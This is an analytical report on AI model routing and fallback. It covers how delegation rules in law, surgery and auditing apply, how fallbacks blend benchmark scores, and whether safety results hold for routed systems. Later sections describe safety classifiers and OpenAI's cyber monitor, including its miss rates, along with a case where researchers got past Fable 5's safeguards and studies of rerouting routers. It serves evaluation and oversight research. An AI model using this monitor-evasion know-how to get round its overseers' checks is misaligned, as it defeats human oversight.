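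A lead auditor that ticks the box for participating firms also declares that it has taken responsibility for their work. If it doesn't want that responsibility, it can divide responsibility with another firm under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*. The standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024). When responsibility is divided, the lead auditor must name the other firm in the audit report itself, whatever that firm's share of the hours, and state how much of the company's accounts that firm audited. The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed. If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications, it cannot divide responsibility and must do the necessary work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign.

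The 5% threshold is easy to administer, but hours are a crude measure of importance. A firm that spent 4% of the hours on the company's riskiest subsidiary would not be named. The form also omits outside specialists the auditor hires, such as an expert who values hard-to-price assets, even when the audit depends on their judgement.

PCAOB staff reported in 2025 that they were still finding many errors in the forms auditors filed, including mistakes about whether a firm had reached 5%. *PCAOB Fines Four Accounting Firms for Failing to File Form APs*, in CPA Practice Advisor, describes sanctions against firms that had not filed until the regulator intervened. When firms have a duty to report who did the work, someone evidently needs to check the reports.

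### Four tests

Four facts about a handover recur in these rules, though only supervision matters in all three professions.

| Test | Law | Surgery | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the client choose a particular person? | The client can refuse a temporary lawyer who works without close supervision | A chosen surgeon needs the patient's consent before a substitute operates | Shareholders rarely have a choice, but the form names the partner in charge |
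| Does confidential material leave the circle? | The lawyer needs consent before outsiders receive it | The substitution rule doesn't depend on this | The naming rules don't depend on this |
| Does the fee depend on who does the work? | If the firm bills the work as an expense, it can't add a profit without the client's agreement | The substitution rule doesn't depend on this | The naming rules don't depend on this |
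| Does someone competent supervise? | Close supervision can make notice unnecessary | The surgeon must tell the patient whether they will supervise | The lead auditor either takes responsibility or names the other firm in its report |

Supervision affects disclosure differently in each profession. In law, it can replace disclosure because the client hired a firm and the firm still controls the work. In surgery, it cannot, because the patient agreed to have a particular person operate. In auditing, it determines how prominently the other firm's name appears.

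### A contract-review tool that switches models

Suppose a company buying a rival asks its law firm to search the rival's 4,000 supplier contracts for clauses that let a supplier leave after a sale. The firm tests an AI review tool on a sample, finds it accurate and starts work. After 2,500 contracts, the tool's model becomes overloaded, and the tool sends the remaining 1,500 to a fallback model.

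The client chose the law firm and probably has no view about the model, so the switch alone doesn't give the client a right to object. The client would have that right if the firm had promised to use a particular model, or if the client's guidelines for its lawyers listed approved models. In either case, the firm could treat the overload as an emergency only if the contracts were too urgent to wait.

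If the same company runs both models under the same terms, the client's documents have gone no further than the client expected. If another company runs the fallback model, the tool has sent them to a company the law firm has not vetted. Data-protection law has its own requirements for such subcontractors, but the lawyer's duty of confidentiality applies regardless. The lawyer needs consent before the documents are sent, so a notice after the switch comes too late. The firm has to either obtain consent in advance for every company the tool might use or turn off fallbacks to companies the client has not approved.

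The fee matters if the firm passes on the tool's charges as an expense. Say the tool charges 40 cents a contract for the first model and 10 cents for the fallback. The firm's actual cost is

2,500 × $0.40 + 1,500 × $0.10 = $1,150,

whereas billing every contract at the first model's price would bring in $1,600. The firm would be overcharging its client by $450 before overheads, possibly without knowing it. If it pays a flat subscription for the tool and charges nothing extra, the switch has no effect on the bill.

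Supervision causes the most trouble. Suppose one in ten of the 4,000 contracts contains the clause, and the first model misses 2% of these clauses. The firm would expect to miss 8 of the 400. If the fallback misses 8%, it misses 12 of the 150 clauses in the 1,500 contracts it handled, and the total for both models rises to 17. Under Formal Opinion 512, the firm's test of the first model justified reading only a sample, but that test did not cover the fallback. The lawyer should test the fallback separately or reread its 1,500 contracts, and can do neither without knowing where the switch occurred.

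The lawyer therefore needs to know about the switch in every version of this case, but the client only in some. The tool's supplier should record which model serves each contract and alert the firm when the model changes, so that the firm can decide what to tell the client. If the firm later discovers that the missed clauses have harmed the client, it will have to tell the client anyway, because the ABA's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to inform current clients of their material errors.

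### Is a model a delegate or a tool?

Unlike a model, a human delegate usually has a licence that can be revoked and owes duties of loyalty and confidentiality. The human can also usually explain a decision when questioned, whereas the explanation a model gives on request may not reflect how it reached the answer.

These differences could make disclosure more important. The ABA's committee let firms stay silent about temporary lawyers partly because firms can discipline or dismiss them, but nobody can discipline a model. The committee also advised lawyers to vet outside providers by checking references, interviewing the main people involved and, in some cases, visiting the premises. It recommended closer scrutiny of work by lawyers trained in countries with lax standards, and perhaps treating those lawyers as nonlawyers. A firm can vet the company behind a model in much the same way, but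 it has to judge the model itself mostly by test results, which are of no use if the firm doesn't know which model it is using.

But law firms don't announce which search engine or word processor they use, and several reasons for identifying human helpers apply poorly to software. The ABA's committee advised lawyers to check that an outside provider does not also work for the client's opponents. Those opponents almost certainly use any popular model too, but this matters only if the company that runs it fails to keep each side's information separate. The battery in *Perna* depended on a surgeon touching the patient, and nothing comparable happens when the wrong model processes a contract.

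Auditing rules currently treat AI as a tool, at least by omission. Form AP covers other accounting firms, so it would not list a model, however much of the audit the model performed. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page for late 2026 lists no project to change the form, but it lists planned staff guidance on auditors' use of what the board calls "super intelligence".

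The two arguments concern different people. Because a model has no licence or duties, the lawyer has a strong reason to know which model did the work, but a weaker reason to tell the client, who hired the lawyer to make that kind of judgement. If the model is a tool, the lawyer may not have to name it to the client, but that doesn't excuse the supplier from telling the lawyer. Medicine treats some products this way. US law requires clinicians to record the manufacturer and lot number of the childhood vaccines they give, which allows a bad batch to be traced, although few parents ask for the number.

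Whether a tool's brand is worth mentioning also depends on whether the products are interchangeable. A letter reads the same whichever word processor the lawyer used, but two models can interpret the same clause differently. LSU Law's *Ghost Surgery* observes that patients and jurors don't believe surgeons are interchangeable either.

The medical cases also help separate two complaints about AI providers. A provider that exaggerates a model's test scores resembles the surgeon in *Howard*, who allegedly misrepresented himself but did operate. A provider that serves another model under the requested model's name resembles the doctors in *Perna*. Anthropic's original restriction on Fable 5 falls between the two, because the requested model did the work but Anthropic had deliberately made it worse at the task.

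All these rules assume that a responsible professional stands between the delegate and the client. Someone who asks a chat service about their own lease has no such professional and must check the answer themselves, usually with less skill than a lawyer. The group-practice rule from *Perna* is a reasonable model for what they should be told. A user who chooses an automatic setting, knowing that several models may answer, is like a patient who accepts any surgeon in the group. A user who picks a model by name has made a more specific choice, as Perna said he did, and a help page saying that the service sometimes switches models is poor evidence that this user agreed to a substitute.

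## What a test score means when several models answer

People who choose a model by its published test scores assume that the model produced all the answers. When a system routes between models, several may contribute to a score published under one name. That score can still predict how well the service will perform, but it no longer measures the requested model. To separate the model's performance from the service's, an evaluator has to know which model handled each task.

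### The score of a routed system

Suppose model *i* serves a share *s*ᵢ of a test's tasks and gets a proportion *a*ᵢ of them right. The system's score is the sum over its *n* models:

*S* = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the model's accuracy on the tasks it received. Replacing it with the model's accuracy on the whole test generally gives the wrong answer unless the router assigns tasks at random.

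The earlier example of easy and hard requests shows the size of the error. Both models got 98% of the easy 70% right, but the strong one got 71% of the hard 30% and the weak one 38%, which made them about 90% and 80% accurate overall. If the router sends the easy requests to the weak model and the hard ones to the strong model, the system scores

0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 71 = 89.9%.

Weighting the models' overall accuracies by their share of requests would give 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83%. A router that did the reverse would score 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 38 = 80%, while weighting the overall accuracies would give 87%. Its score would be no better than the weak model's alone, even though the strong model would answer 70% of requests.

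A safety classifier flags requests by topic, and the flagged requests may be harder or easier than the rest of the test, so an evaluator can't tell in advance whether the shortcut will give a result that is too high or too low.

### Testing Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers flagged many of the test questions that evaluators put to Fable 5. Claude Code automatically fell back to Opus 4.8 and recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Most evaluators used the API, which returned a refusal for each flagged request unless they had set up the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a choice between "pure" evaluations, which try to isolate Fable 5, and "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks.

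Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, tested Fable 5 before the launch with the fallback on, so its published scores blend answers from more than one model. It ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of practical office work (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

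On Humanity's Last Exam, the fallback rate was 9% and the blended score was 53%. Opus 4.8 alone had scored just under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the whole test, Fable 5 got about 54% of the remaining questions right, so the fallback hardly affected this result.

The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, another independent tester, used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). With the fallback, the system scored 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the ranking from second to 94th. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

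Fable 5 correctly answered at least 89% of the GPQA questions it didn't refuse, although the lower score alone might suggest that it was poor at science. The difference of 37.62 points between the two scores comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.62% of the test. It therefore answered at most 62.38% of the questions, and its correct answers made up 55.56% of the test. The lower score is still realistic for a developer who hasn't set up a fallback and gets no answer to a flagged question.

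At the other extreme, every task on ProgramBench triggered a fallback. In this test, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form, the machine code a computer runs. Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for the less restricted Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Any ProgramBench score for Fable 5 with fallback would have come partly or wholly from Opus 4.8.

### A composite that doesn't add up

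Agents' Last Exam gives agents long professional tasks whose results a program can check. Fable 5 was tested in Claude Code, which could switch models mid-task. According to The Batch, the classifiers intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The composite score was 22.0%.

These figures are inconsistent if all of them describe the same set of runs. With 35% of tasks diverted, the composite should be

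0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%.

A composite of 22.0% would require only about 15% of tasks to have been diverted.

Repeated runs may explain part of the discrepancy. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the 22.0% composite as the rate of full passes over the 152 distinct tasks in the public set. No whole number of passes out of 152 gives 22.0%, but 33.5 does, so the evaluators probably ran some tasks more than once and averaged the results. The paper also reports the variation between repeated runs for Fable 5 in one of the three difficulty tiers. If the split between untouched and diverted tasks counted runs instead, or used a single run of each task, it would not have to agree with the composite. Without the counts behind each percentage, it is safer to treat the two as separate measurements.

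The lower pass rate on diverted tasks is also weak evidence that switching hurt performance. There were only about 50 such tasks, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The diverted tasks might also have been harder. One way to check is to look at another model's results on the same tasks. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% on the full set, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard.

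### Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI published enough detail to reconstruct one result, from SRE Bench. The benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Security analysts need this skill to study malicious software, so the tasks often set off Anthropic's classifiers.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks were "fallback-assisted", with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the substitutes. The score was 22.90% (60 passes) when passes on these tasks counted and 10.69% (28 passes) when Vals AI treated them as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the other 32 passes came from the 195 assisted tasks.

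The 262 tasks are not repeated runs. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) describes 262 different compiled programs, or binaries, produced by building 19 original programs in many versions. An agent solves a binary only if it completes all six of the exercises set for it. The published margin of error also fits a single run. For tests taken once, Vals AI uses the standard error, which for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is

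√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)).

With *p* = 0.229 and *n* = 262, this gives 2.60 percentage points, which matches the published figure. But in the same announcement, Vals AI says 23 of 267 "tasks" on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1 were fallback-assisted. That test has only about 100 tasks, so the 267 almost certainly include repeated runs.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced SRE Bench, gives another score for Fable 5.1. It also counts 60 solved binaries, but divides by the 223 that produced a gradable result. It leaves out 39 binaries on which the run ended in a refusal or exceeded the amount of text the model could handle.

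| Tasks counted | Passes counted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | By any model | 60/262 | 22.9% |
| Only those with a gradable result | By any model | 60/223 | 26.9% |
| All | Only without fallback | 28/262 | 10.7% |
| Only those without fallback | Only without fallback | 28/67 | 41.8% |

### What Fable 5.1 could do alone

None of these is the score Fable 5.1 would have earned if it had done every task itself. That score depends on how it would have done on the 195 assisted tasks. It would have scored 28/262, or 10.69%, if it had failed all of them, and (28 + 195)/262, or 85.1%, if it had passed all of them.

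The distance between these bounds always equals the share of assisted tasks, here 74.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where only 8.6% of runs were assisted, the bounds are 79.0% and 87.6%. The published margin of 2.60 points on SRE Bench covers only the chance variation between tasks, not the much larger uncertainty about what Fable 5.1 would have done without the fallback. It probably understates even the chance variation, because the 262 binaries come from just 19 programs.

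An evaluator could narrow the bounds by assuming that Fable 5.1 would have done as well on the assisted tasks as on the others. This gives 41.8%, but the assumption may not hold because a classifier selected the assisted tasks non-randomly.

Testing the model without safeguards is more informative. Spence and colleagues report that Mythos 5.1 solved 53.3% of the binaries on an average attempt, or 53.9% with clearer instructions on how the test graded malware removal. If Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, Fable 5.1's own ability may be well above 22.9%.

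But the Mythos test also used different software to run the model and had no spending limit. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 of the 262 binaries (30.5%) in the public test, and 55.8% in the same unrestricted conditions as Mythos 5.1. Refusals can't have lowered its public score much, because only eight runs produced no gradable result. Much of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could likewise come from the test conditions.

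The results on protected binaries are another clue. About half the binaries in SRE Bench contain defences against analysis, such as encrypted code and checks for debugging tools. Among binaries built the same way, Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 exercises out of six without these defences and 0.32 with them. Opus 5, tested separately, averaged 0.33 on protected binaries. The defences hardly affected Mythos 5.1, which still solved at least half the protected binaries on an average attempt.

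One possible explanation is that the defences triggered the classifiers and Opus 5 then did most of the work recorded under Fable 5.1's name. A list of the tasks that involved a fallback would let readers test this. The stricter limits in the public test may also have contributed.

### Leaving refusals out

Dropping refused tasks from the calculation fairly measures a model's own ability only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others.

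GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result on only 181 of the 262 binaries in the public test, mostly because it refused many of the others on safety grounds. It solved 149, which is 82.3% of the graded binaries but 56.9% of all 262. None of the graded binaries were games or firmware (the software built into devices), so the 82.3% covers just three of the test's five subjects.

When Spence and colleagues tested Astra without safeguards, its weakest subject was games. It succeeded on about 68% of attempts at them, compared with at least 88% in each of the other four subjects. Leaving out refusals had removed the tasks it was most likely to fail. The researchers warn that scores for graded tasks are not success rates for the whole test.

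### When two models share a task

Counting every assisted task as a failure also has a drawback, because the first model may have done much of the work before the switch. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, from the biology company LatchBio, reports that on most of the company's tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Typically, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Fallback partway through was also common in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, puts the rate on Terminal-Bench at 20.9% of attempts.

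If Fable 5.1 begins a task and Opus 5 finishes it, a pass reflects the work of both models. A substitute may also fail because it inherited a bad plan. The result of a shared task is therefore weak evidence of how either model would have done alone.

The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured in sessions, tasks or tokens. For Fable 5, Anthropic put the rate at fewer than 5% of sessions, and Artificial Analysis put it at about 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. The last two figures don't show that the rate halved, because if 8% of tasks switched halfway through and all tasks were equally long, fallback models would also produce 4% of the tokens.

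### How Inspect records a fallback

Evaluators can record these switches as they happen. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running AI tests, lets users list up to three fallback models for Anthropic's API to try in order. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the log entry for each answer includes the model that produced it. If a fallback model answered, the log also records the requested model, the serving model and the number of requests the fallback served.

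Inspect adds up these numbers for each task, so an evaluator can tell a task with one fallback from a task with fifty. After a classifier has declined one request, the API may send later ones directly to the substitute model, and Inspect counts those too, even though no model declined them. It also marks where in the conversation the switch occurred.

Some details could mislead an evaluator who is analysing the logs:

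- The field called "model" holds the serving model in the main record of an answer but the requested model in the record of the fallback.
- A task's total includes any fallback by a model that grades the answers, so a high count doesn't always mean that the tested model was replaced.
- When a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API doesn't report which category of risk triggered it. An evaluator can count the switches but can't sort them by cause.
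- The setting works only with Anthropic's own API. If an evaluator reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, Inspect displays a warning and ignores it.

Because of the last limitation, two laboratories could run the same test on Fable 5 and get different scores. One score would include help from Opus 4.8, and the other would include Fable 5's refusals.

A refusal is easy to overlook because the API returns it as a normal response, not an error. By default, Inspect then scores the task, typically as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Two models could each score 60 out of 100, one because it got 40 tasks wrong and the other because it refused 40. Improving the first score requires a more capable model, while improving the second requires a more selective classifier.

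Inspect has an option that turns each refusal into an error and reports the category of risk. Used alone, this option stops the whole test at the first refusal, so an evaluator who wants complete results must also set Inspect to continue after errors.

These records depend on what the provider's API reports. They will not reveal a switch that the provider conceals.

### Scores that expire

A score can become outdated without any change to the model's name. After the June tests, Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then rereleased it with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, retested it. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, down from 65.5% in the company's earlier *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

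Almost all of the loss came from one kind of task. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on "observability" tasks, which involve finding faults from the records that running software produces, but by only two points on integration tasks. The score on Mercor's test of law, banking and consulting work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A consultancy could have kept using the June results, but a team that had picked Fable 5 for debugging needed to test it again.

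Developers often request a fixed version of a model to protect themselves against changing aliases. That would not have helped here, because "Fable 5" already named one version, and the change was in the safeguards around it.

Anthropic created a similar problem when it replaced its hidden restriction on frontier AI development with a visible fallback. A test of Fable 5 on this kind of work in the first two days may have measured a deliberately weakened version of the model, and the same test a week later may have measured Opus 4.8.

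Scores can also change because the test changed. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index in June and 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the component tests with newer versions, so the lower score doesn't mean that the service got worse. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a later results page, puts Opus 5.5 first with 38.2%. By then the public set had 147 tasks instead of 152, so part of Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5, which scored 22.0%, may come from the changed tasks.

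### Studies that name only "ChatGPT"

Reproducing a result is harder still if the researchers report only that they tested "ChatGPT". In September 2025, that name covered several models, and the mix depended on the user's plan and the questions asked. After OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users that December, a free account would usually get the fast model. Someone who repeated a September study in January could get different results even if neither team had made a mistake.

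Even the order of the questions can affect the score. Suppose a researcher enters 100 questions in one sitting and a smaller model takes over after the first 60. If the main model is right 90% of the time and the smaller one 80%, the expected score is

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%.

This calculation assumes the questions are in random order. If they run from easy to hard, the smaller model gets the hard ones, and the researcher may conclude that ChatGPT struggles with difficult questions even though the usage limit caused part of the drop in accuracy.

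Naming the model as well as the product helps but may not be enough. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is 16 passes against 8 out of 101 tasks, so chance could account for some of the difference. The two products also give the model different tools, so the gap isn't evidence of routing. But it suggests that a result from one product may not apply to another that offers the same model.

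Researchers who access a model through an unofficial reseller, or "shadow API", also face the risk that the reseller served a different model from the one they asked for.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator has to decide what the score is for. A company choosing a service needs the blended score, provided its own work would trigger the fallback about as often as the test did. Anyone studying what a model can do or testing its safety needs results from that model alone. A developer who doesn't plan to set up a fallback needs a score that counts refusals as failures.

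The same records can support all three. A report on a routed system should include:

- the requested model, the product or API, the subscription plan if there is one, the settings and the dates of the test;
- whether fallback was on, and which models could take over;
- the number of tasks and the number of runs of each;
- the number of runs with no fallback, with a fallback and with a final refusal, and the number of passes in each group;
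- the share of requests or output tokens that each model served, with the unit stated;
- the lowest and highest scores that the requested model could have earned alone;
- other models' results on the tasks without fallback, so that readers can judge whether those tasks were unusually easy.

Readers can adjust a score to their own work if they know how many runs passed with and without a fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the figures for Fable 5.1 imply 211 passes in 244 unassisted runs (86.5%) and 16 in 23 assisted runs (69.6%). A company whose tasks triggered a fallback 2% of the time could expect a score of about 86%, and one whose tasks did so 30% of the time could expect about 81%. Both estimates assume that the company's flagged and unflagged tasks resemble those in the test, and the 81% estimate is rough because there were only 23 assisted runs.

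Evaluators who keep their questions private can still publish a numbered list of tasks showing which models served each one and what the result was. This reveals nothing about the questions, and it would have resolved most of the open points about SRE Bench and Agents' Last Exam.

If the service doesn't disclose which model answered, the evaluator can't fill in the shares or calculate the bounds. The score then applies to a product such as ChatGPT, on a particular plan between two dates, and the report should not attribute it to a model.

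## Whether a model's safety evidence covers the routed system

Before a developer releases a model, it usually tests how often the model helps with harmful requests and publishes the results in a system card. A provider that routes between several tested models might argue that each one passed, so the service as a whole is safe. That conclusion depends on three further conditions:

- The developers tested each model on the kind of requests that the router sends it.
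- The provider has measured how often the router chooses wrongly.
- Handing a conversation from one model to another causes no failures that neither model would have had alone.

### From two models to one system

Suppose model A complies with 0.1% of harmful requests and model B with 2%. Weighting the models as for a routed test score, if B receives 10% of the harmful requests, the system complies with

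0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

of them. If B receives half of the harmful requests, the figure rises to 1.05%.

The provider's overall traffic figures would not distinguish these cases. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a router that sends 10% of all requests to B could send it 100 of the harmful ones or 500.

B's 2% compliance rate is also an average, and the router may not send B a representative sample of harmful requests. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are blatant and B complies with 0.5% of those, while the other 20% are subtle and B complies with 8%. If the router sends the blatant requests to A and the subtle ones to B, then B receives 20% of the harmful requests, and the simple calculation predicts an overall compliance rate of 0.48%. The true rate is at least 1.6%, because B complies with 8% of the 20% it receives.

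An overseer who can't trust the router has to assume that it sends every harmful request to the model with the highest compliance rate, which here is 2%. If A complies with requests that B refuses, a router that always chose the wrong model could raise the system's rate slightly above that, to 2.1%. With ten models that each comply with a different 2% of requests, the rate could reach 20%. Adding a model can therefore weaken the guarantee even if the new model is as safe as the others.

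The worst-case rule is useful because it requires no evidence about the router. If the worst case is acceptable, the overseer can stop there. Otherwise, the safety of the service depends on how well the router works.

### Which model gets the harmful requests

Routers that try to save money can send harmful requests mostly to the less safe model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave 50 harmful test requests to three open routers that chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Mistral-7B. The routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to GPT-4o. When the requests were plainly worded, GPT-4o refused them all and Mistral complied with them all. If the routers split plainly worded requests in the same proportions, the three routed systems complied with 96%, 92% and 52% of them. Choosing a model by coin toss would have given about 50%. An overseer would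 have learned almost nothing about the safety of these systems from a perfect safety record for GPT-4o.

The router that sent 4% of harmful requests to GPT-4o also sent it every problem in a set of simple arithmetic problems. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers sorted requests by category rather than difficulty. Two commercial routers from Amazon, choosing between other pairs of models, sent 69.3% and 10% of the harmful requests to the stronger model, so the problem varies between products. The models are now old, and these percentages don't describe any current service.

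Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) ran one of the open routers on messages from a public chat collection, with the router set to send half of ordinary requests to the stronger model. Messages about self-harm reached that model about 19 percentage points less often than ordinary messages of similar length, and harassing messages also reached it less often. The stronger model isn't necessarily safer, but a developer who tested both models on the same share of such messages would not have matched the mix each model receives in use.

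Newer commercial routers also sort by topic. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions, 100 from each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work. They compared each router with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that cost the same as the router. No router beat the random choice. The routers fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, though the smallest gap could be due to chance.

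Choosing randomly between the two models did well partly because the models were well chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Even routing by each question's true difficulty gained at most one point from having more than two models available. So which models were available mattered more than how questions were routed between them. The same could be true of safety, in which case removing the least safe model would help more than improving the router.

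Wang and colleagues also found that the routers' choices had little to do with how difficult a question was. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to one model.

The researchers trace this to the usual goal of getting the most correct answers for the money. In a common statistical model of tests, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

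σ(θ − *d*) = 1/(1 + e^(*d* − θ)).

If a strong model has ability θ = 2 and a weak one has θ = 0, their chances of correctly answering a question of medium difficulty, *d* = 1, are 73% and 27%, so using the strong model adds 46 points. On a very hard question, *d* = 4, the chances are 12% and 2%, so it adds 10 points. A router that maximises correct answers per dollar will therefore use the strong model for medium questions and the weak one for the hardest. Because this measure doesn't include harm, a router can maximise it and still send dangerous requests to the wrong model.

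These tests used single questions from English benchmarks and did not measure safety. They show only that a commercial router's choices may not follow the property an overseer cares about. *The Routing Plateau* reports that twelve routers, on average, picked a model that got the answer wrong 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because fewer models can answer a hard question.

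People can also manipulate routers deliberately, as Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, showed for both open and commercial ones.

### Sending risky requests to a less capable model

For cyberattacks and dangerous biology, providers deliberately send risky requests to a weaker model. A harmful answer does damage only if it is good enough to use, so a less capable model that complies may do less harm than a more capable one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reason for falling back to Opus 5, which can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. When the worst-case rule is applied to these risks, "weakest model" therefore means the most capable one.

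Two figures describe the classifier that decides when to switch. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. Suppose a harmful answer does 10 units of damage if it comes from the strong model and 2 if it comes from the substitute. With a recall of 90%, the average damage per harmful request is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8,

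compared with 10 without the classifier and 1 if the provider blocked flagged requests altogether. Raising recall to 99% lowers the average to 2.08, of which 1.98 comes from the substitute. The better the classifier gets, the more the remaining risk depends on the substitute, which therefore needs its own tests on dangerous requests.

Each missed request causes a loss of 8 units, the difference between the two models' answers. A false alarm gives an innocent user a lower-quality answer, plus any delay. Each false alarm does less harm than a miss, but there can be far more of them. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

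### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags content related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content. A slower reasoning model then judges whether the flagged content is harmful or belongs to a high-risk category that both attackers and defenders use. The results help OpenAI decide which requests to reroute.

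OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. Cybersecurity experts labelled the examples.

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On this set, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the prompts it should have caught, and about three quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, which should raise recall, but a much smaller share of it is dangerous, which tends to lower precision. The card reports neither recall nor precision for live use. The monitor also can't catch anything its first stage misses, because those exchanges never reach the reasoning model.

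OpenAI also had outside testers search for misses. They spent 2,151 hours and filed 279 reports, of which experts confirmed 132. The confirmed reports identify known gaps, but they don't give a miss rate because the testers were looking for failures and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they made.

False alarms can also reduce safety. OpenAI lists low precision as a remaining risk because reviewers who must work through many innocent cases take longer to find a real attacker. It also notes that someone might collect useful help from many requests that each look low-risk, a risk that the error rate for single requests doesn't capture.

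### Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately broad, to leave what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. If a classifier makes a small mistake, the request that gets through will probably be borderline rather than one of the most dangerous.

An incident in June tested that reasoning. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then found in tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, the requests that the safeguards missed did little harm, because the substitute model could have given the same help.

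But the same finding weakens the case for the remedy. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The user can still get the vulnerabilities unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The new classifier may stop more dangerous uses of the technique, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its classifier, which had diverted even questions about lab results or symptoms. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 still falls back to Opus 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

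The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks had included 10 harmful requests. After the update there would be 150 fallbacks, and the reduction would be 85% whether they included all 10 harmful requests or only 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

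### Unfamiliar kinds of harm

A classifier's error rates also depend on how closely new requests resemble the ones it learned from. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that try to pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. They used 393 harmful requests in seven categories, with answers from 44 models. At least one model had answered each request safely, so a perfect router would have avoided every harmful answer.

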